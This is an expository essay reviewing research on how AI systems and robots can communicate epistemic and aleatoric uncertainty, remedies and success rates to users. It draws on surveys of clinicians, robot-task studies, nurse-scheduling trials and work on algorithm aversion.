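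Better understanding did not make people better at catching mistakes. Of the five errors in each round, they corrected an average of 4.25 when the errors involved unfamiliar animals and 4.57 when they involved cats and dogs, though they were about half a second faster with the unfamiliar animals. Harris and colleagues suggest that people may have become complacent when the program's warnings made obvious sense.

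The comparison also only roughly matches the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A squirrel, like the glass mug, is clearly missing from the training data. But a badly lit photograph of a cat may be ambiguous to anyone, or a better-trained program may get it right.

Participants in the house-price experiments could respond to uncertainty only by moving their estimates towards the advice or leaving them unchanged. The buyer in the aunt example has more options. If the aunt says she is unsure because she lacks experience, the buyer can ask an agent who sells luxury homes in the city. If she says the prices of such homes vary, another agent will probably give a similar range, and an inspection of the house would be more useful. A buyer could fully understand this difference and still give the aunt's estimate the same weight in both cases, so weight of advice would not reveal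 that understanding.

### Asking clinicians what they would do next

People do seem to treat the kinds of uncertainty differently when asked about the next step. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 licensed prescribers in the United States, three quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. The survey asked them to imagine an AI system that prescribes drugs by itself but passes a case to them when its confidence is low.

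In Scenario A, the system is unsure because several drugs are clinically defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour one. In Scenario B, it is unsure because its training data contains few patients like this one. LaRocco and colleagues treat A as aleatoric and B as epistemic, but they did not use those names in the survey.

Of the clinicians who answered, 59.8% said the two scenarios required a fundamentally different approach to reviewing the case. A further 22.7% would review the two cases in the same way, 9.8% thought only small changes were needed, and the remaining 7.6% did not know.

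The clinicians also chose what the system should show them. In Scenario A, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing drugs with the system's relative confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data, with no recommendation. In Scenario B, the share who wanted the summary fell to 36.9%, and the share who wanted only the clinical data rose to 46.9%. Both shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001 in a test comparing each clinician's two answers).

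LaRocco and colleagues had predicted this pattern because clinicians tend to defer to a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, which is most dangerous when the system has no relevant experience behind the recommendation. In Scenario A, by contrast, the list of options draws on real evidence and could help the clinician choose. But abstention was not the majority choice even in Scenario B. More than a third of the clinicians still wanted to see the options, and some wrote that they wanted both the options and the bare data.

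The clinicians were wary of such systems in general. No more than 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions or refill high-risk ones without a clinician's approval, and only 23.5% supported it even for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. This wariness could have raised the demand for abstention overall, but it can't easily explain the difference between the scenarios, since the same people answered both questions.

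Other features of the survey make its percentages weaker evidence than they appear. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system. They read the two scenarios side by side, and the first question was whether the difference between them should change how they approached the review, which encourages people to look for a difference. By contrast, each person in Holstein and colleagues' first experiment saw only one label.

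The answers are also stated preferences, since nobody reviewed a case. A clinician who says that a patient unlike the training data calls for a fundamentally different approach might still glance at the recommended drug and approve it at the end of a long shift. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when clinicians are short of time. They also did not ask what the different approach would be, so the 59.8% may include people with quite different ideas about it.

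Scenario A isn't a clean example of chance, either. Doctors may be unable to choose between two drugs because no one has compared them properly, in which case a clinical trial could settle the matter. The scenario somewhat resembles that of a robot that knows two good ways to grip a mug. A closer match for the wet cup would be a patient whose response depends on something the records leave out, such as an allergy. The right next step would be to ask the patient or order a test, which neither a list of drugs nor a blank screen would prompt the clinician to do.

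LaRocco and colleagues also argue that responsibility for harm to a patient should depend on the kind of uncertainty. In a case like A, they would assign more of the responsibility to the clinician who made the final choice, and in a case like B, more to the developer. Their survey doesn't test this, because its questions about blame varied the system's confidence and whether it had referred the case to a clinician, but not the kind of uncertainty.

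Non-experts who trained a classifier to recognise cards could also tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart in some situations, but this did not help them choose better training images. The clinicians had an easier task, because each scenario gave the reason for the system's low confidence in plain words. The reason in Scenario B, that the system had seen few patients like this one, strongly hints that training on more of them might help, but the survey did not ask the clinicians whether they expected that.

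A small change to the house-price task could test this directly. After seeing the AI's range, participants could spend part of their bonus either on training the AI with more sales of similar houses or on an inspection of the house being priced. People who understood the labels should choose training when knowledge uncertainty was high and the inspection when data uncertainty was high, even if they gave the AI's first estimate the same weight in both cases.

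## What should a robot say about limits that training can and cannot remove?

Most experiments have tested messages that come naturally to engineers, such as ranges and uncertainty ratings, but someone deciding whether to hand a robot a mug may want different information. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what information people without robotics training find useful when a robot is about to attempt an unfamiliar task.

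### What people want to know

The researchers recruited 112 people online and kept the answers of 101. They judged 16 kitchen tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator, with real results taken from three published evaluations. Before each task, participants saw up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, the way it would most likely fail, and the same two facts about past attempts at a similar task. Everyone saw all 16 combinations, including one with no information. After seeing the information for each task, they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random so that the chance of a success matched the robot's real success rate.

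Only the estimated success rate made people significantly better at predicting whether the robot would succeed. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. The way predictions were inferred may partly explain this. The researchers never asked for a prediction outright, and they counted a neutral answer about confidence in the robot as a prediction of failure.

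The "estimates" were also better than a real robot could supply, because the researchers took them from the actual results for the same task. The experiment therefore shows how people use accurate estimates, but not whether robots can produce them.

People also valued the descriptions of failures. In the final questionnaire, 63% found it useful to know the robot's likely failure and 71% to know about past failures on a similar task, compared with 79% and 84% for the two success rates. The descriptions didn't make people more comfortable with letting the robot do the task, but arguably they shouldn't when they warn that the robot may drop a vase.

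When Sheidlower and colleagues asked what else would help, 38 people wanted more of the same information. The next most common request was for information about the robot's capabilities, including its strength, dexterity and sensing. Some asked about learning, and one wrote that understanding how the robot learns from past mistakes "would help me trust it more". These requests come close to Lee's distinction, because strength and sensors limit a robot in ways that training can't change. But the study didn't show anyone the two kinds of uncertainty, and the researchers leave for future work the question of how people decide whether to teach a robot.

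Another 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. They too found all four kinds of information useful, and they worried more about damage. One was concerned about a can landing on the ceramic tile floor. A success rate doesn't address that worry, because failing to pick up a can and cracking a tile with one both count as a single failure.

### Four messages about a cup

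The table shows four ways the cup robot could describe its three limits. Its camera can't tell wet cups from dry ones, so the robot gives every ordinary cup the same 73% chance.

| Form of message | Glass mug | Cup that may be wet | Top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage | "I have a 50% chance of putting this away safely." | "I have a 73% chance of putting this away safely." | "I have a 0% chance of putting this away safely." |
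| Two labelled levels | "Uncertainty from lack of experience: high. Uncertainty from chance: not yet known." | "Uncertainty from lack of experience: low. Uncertainty from chance: high." | "Uncertainty from lack of experience: low. Uncertainty from chance: low." |
| Likely failure | "The mug may slip out of my gripper." | "The cup may slip out of my gripper." | "My gripper will stop short of the shelf." |
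| Named remedy | "Ten more examples with glass mugs would probably help." | "More examples like these won't help. Please check the cup for anything my camera can't show." | "Training won't help, because my arm is too short. I can use a lower shelf." |

The percentage has the best evidence behind it, since people in the experiment by Sheidlower and colleagues trusted robots more when the success rate was higher and predicted better when they saw the robot's estimate. To be truthful, the percentage must be *calibrated*, meaning that the robot succeeds in about 73% of the attempts it gives a 73% chance. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, point out that calibrated predictions can still be useless. The cup robot's 73% is nearly so, because it is right on average but wrong for every individual cup. The 50% for the glass mug can't be checked, because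 there are no attempts to compare it with.

A count would be more informative than a percentage. "I have put away 290 of 400 cups like this" and "I have never tried a glass mug" show how much evidence the robot has without using technical terms. The robot needs only a record of its attempts and a sensible rule for which cups are alike. That rule matters to users, as 19 of the online participants said the value of past results depended on how similar the tasks were. But a count describes what the robot can do now, and an owner could still wrongly conclude that after 400 attempts, more teaching would not help.

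The evidence for two labelled levels is weaker. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, people who saw such ratings relied on the advice about equally whichever kind of uncertainty was high. The levels are accurate only if the robot can estimate the two kinds separately, which image classifiers often failed to do in tests. The levels are also misleading for the top shelf, where two "low" ratings sound like good news.

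To describe a likely failure, the robot must predict how an attempt would go wrong, but it doesn't need to know why. Sheidlower and colleagues wrote their descriptions from videos and deliberately left out speculation about causes. Such a message helps an owner get ready to catch the mug or put a towel on the floor. It doesn't help the owner decide what to teach, because the robot gives the same message for the glass mug and the wet cup.

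Naming a remedy requires the most information. For the shelf, the robot only has to compare two lengths. But it can't detect that the cup is wet, so it can't advise anyone to dry it. It can only report that cups that look the same to its camera sometimes slip and sometimes don't, and that long practice hasn't changed this. Someone who picks up the cup will probably notice that it is wet and know to dry it.

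If a robot says "Ten more examples with glass mugs would probably help", it implies that its gripper can hold glass, that its camera shows enough to guide the grip, and that ten examples is about the right number. High epistemic uncertainty doesn't establish any of this, but records of earlier teaching could. Suppose a manufacturer's records cover 40 kinds of cup that its robots used to drop, and ten demonstrations raised the success rate to 90% for 30 of them. If glass mugs resemble those cups, "probably" means about a 75% chance of reaching that rate, and the manufacturer can check the claim by tracking what happens when owners act on it. A robot without such records should say it doesn't know whether more examples would help.

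### Words, numbers or both

An owner might misread a robot's report that its uncertainty is "high" or that a remedy would "probably" help. Bhatt and colleagues describe research in which members of the public read "very likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a probability of around 60%, although the term is used there for probabilities above 90%.

Numbers have different problems. In one survey that Bhatt and colleagues cite, 20% of German and American participants couldn't pick the biggest risk out of 1%, 5% and 10%. People also react differently to a 20% chance of failure than to an 80% chance of success. Bhatt and colleagues recommend giving words and numbers together where possible, and describing both the good outcome and the bad one. For the glass mug, the robot might say, "Ten examples would probably help. That many worked for 30 of 40 similar cups and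 failed for the other 10."

Adding the number may also protect trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. The texts, on topics such as immigration, expressed uncertainty in words or as numerical ranges. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. A later pair of studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that merely stating that uncertainty exists made information seem less trustworthy, and did so more than giving a range. The paper advises against vague statements such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

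Ranges don't reassure everyone. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that between 25% and 49% of people in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. All of this research concerns numbers from governments, scientists and journalists. People may be more or less forgiving of a robot that gives a vague answer about a mug.

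### "What do I do with the uncertainty?"

Hospital staff who tried a scheduling system were confused by its display of uncertainty and unsure how to use it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent. Sixteen nurses and ward managers used one version that showed each forecast as a line, another that added a shaded band for uncertainty, and a third that also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

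The participants could easily find the days that needed a change of plan. With the shaded band, they averaged 0.94 on a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrong ones. But they averaged only 0.38 when looking for the days with the least uncertainty about care, and 0.31 for the days with the most uncertainty about absences. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, and a note explaining how to read the band didn't correct this.

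The band also made people less confident in their decisions. Average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, or to 4.44 when people could also see past forecasts. Lower confidence could be appropriate if the forecasts deserve less of it, but confidence had no significant relation to how well people did, so there is little sign that the band made them more doubtful when they had reason to be.

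One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another's answer was to plan spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend that such systems suggest actions like this when uncertainty is high, use examples to teach people to read the display, and hide the details until someone asks for them. They derived this advice from the participants' difficulties and haven't tested it. They also displayed only one band, for total uncertainty, so the results don't show whether two would have been clearer or more confusing. Two bands would at least have partly answered the participant who wondered why some days were more predictable than others.

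A layered display would suit the cup robot, because its owner and a software engineer need different information. The first layer could be a short message: "I have never handled a glass mug and might drop it. Ten examples would probably help." An owner who asked for more would see the 50% estimate, the number of attempts and the results of teaching similar cups. A third layer could show the separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates to people who know how the software calculated them. Bhatt and colleagues similarly suggest that precise descriptions of uncertainty help experts, while less precise ones can be enough for everyone else.

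### The risk of promising improvement

Telling users that training would help also tells them that the robot can learn, and people respond strongly to that. In *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 452 people forecast how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day. They practised for eight rounds, then made a paid forecast, saw an adviser's estimate and revised their own. The adviser was either "prediction software" or an "industry expert". Some people first saw the adviser's estimate in the paid round, while others had seen its estimates throughout practice. For half of the second group, the adviser's errors shrank from round to round. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 for ignoring the adviser to 1 for adopting its estimate.

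| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen making errors, no improvement | Seen making errors, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Human expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

People relied much less on software after watching it make errors, unless it was improving. The improving software had a larger average error over the eight rounds, at 6.3% compared with 5.5% for the other software. Preferring it was still reasonable, because its error fell from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the last, and it was the more accurate of the two in most of the later rounds.

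Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found a similar effect when people only read about the improvement. Participants assumed that an algorithm was less able than a person to learn from mistakes. In one study, 400 people rated how much they trusted a psychologist or an algorithm to judge personality traits. Some read that 80% of past judgements were correct. Others read that the figure was 60% for the first three months, 70% for the first six months and 80% for the first year. Average trust in the algorithm was 4.48 out of 7 with the single figure and 5.00 with the improving record, while trust in the psychologist hardly changed.

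Reich and colleagues treat the two records as ending at the same accuracy, but the 80% could also be read as the algorithm's accuracy over the whole year. If it made equally many judgements each month and got 70% right in the first six months, it must then have got 90% right in the last six. Someone who read the figures that way had good reason to trust it more.

A label may be enough to change how much people use a system. Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, ran five studies with 1,167 people who had money at stake in financial or health-related tasks. People used an algorithm more when it was labeled "learning".

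These researchers wanted to overcome people's reluctance to use good algorithms, so they count more reliance as progress. For a robot that hasn't been trained yet, more reliance could be a mistake. Suppose an owner hears that the robot is a good learner and hands it the glass mug now, when its chance of success is 50%. With the earlier losses of 10 points for a broken mug and 3 for putting it away by hand, the owner will lose 2 points more on average than by putting the mug away by hand, even if the robot does learn well. The message should therefore separate what the robot can do now from what it might do after training, for example, "Please don't give me glass mugs yet. Ten examples would probably help, and then we should test me with a cheap one."

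General claims about learning, such as "I learn from my mistakes", are risky for another reason. This one may be true of the glass mug, but it is false of the top shelf and, with the current camera, of wet cups. An owner who heard only this claim might keep sending the robot to the shelf.

None of these experiments included a promise of improvement that then failed, but *When Algorithms Err* (2023) suggests what might happen. Errors early in people's use of an algorithm reduced their reliance on it substantially and persistently, while errors after long use had a smaller, temporary effect. A home robot will probably ask for most of its lessons in its first weeks, so a remedy that fails then could cause a lasting drop in the owner's reliance on the robot. The timing of errors stopped mattering when people had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions, which is a reason to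 let owners choose when and with which mugs to try again.

### Remedies or estimates?

If the robot names a remedy, the owner doesn't have to work out what "epistemic" implies, which is hard because the same pair of estimates can call for different remedies. The owner can also test the message by giving the ten examples and checking the result. Quartey (2026) makes a related argument in the doctoral thesis *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, that a single confidence score can hide differences that matter for what to do next. The robot may need to ask a question if a request is ambiguous, look again if it is unsure of an action's effect, or use a different skill if a plan is infeasible. A robot that chooses between acting, asking and requesting training already has to make this diagnosis, so it might as well tell the owner the result.

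Quartey also warns that one mistake can affect several parts of a robot. If the software takes the glass mug for a ceramic one, its success estimate, its uncertainty and its proposed remedy could all be wrong. Showing the owner more numbers wouldn't expose the mistake, but naming the object might, because an owner holding a glass mug would notice an offer to practise with ceramic ones.

The best argument for showing estimates is that the right decision depends on things the robot doesn't know. Suppose the ten lessons would take 30 points of effort from the owner. If they work, the robot will succeed with 90% of glass mugs, so the owner will lose an average of 1 point per mug instead of 3. With a 75% chance that the lessons work, the expected saving is 1.5 points per mug, and the owner recovers the effort after 20 mugs. With a 25% chance, it takes 60. An owner who washes one glass mug a week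 would wait 20 weeks in the first case and more than a year in the second. "Ten more examples would probably help" could be true and still be bad advice for someone who rarely uses their only glass mug.

Instructions can also discourage people from thinking for themselves. In another part of the nurse scheduling study, the system suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. People liked the reasons but accepted about 4.5 suggestions either way. Eye tracking showed that when the reasons were on screen, people spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the plan. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and took the place of checking. A robot's confident request for ten examples could likewise keep an owner from noticing that the cup was wet.

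A robot would help its owner most by reporting the chance that the remedy works and the evidence for that figure, rather than the two levels of uncertainty. People will differ in how much of this they want to see. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 31 online participants wrote that they preferred real results from similar tasks, and 30 wrote that they preferred the robot's own estimates.
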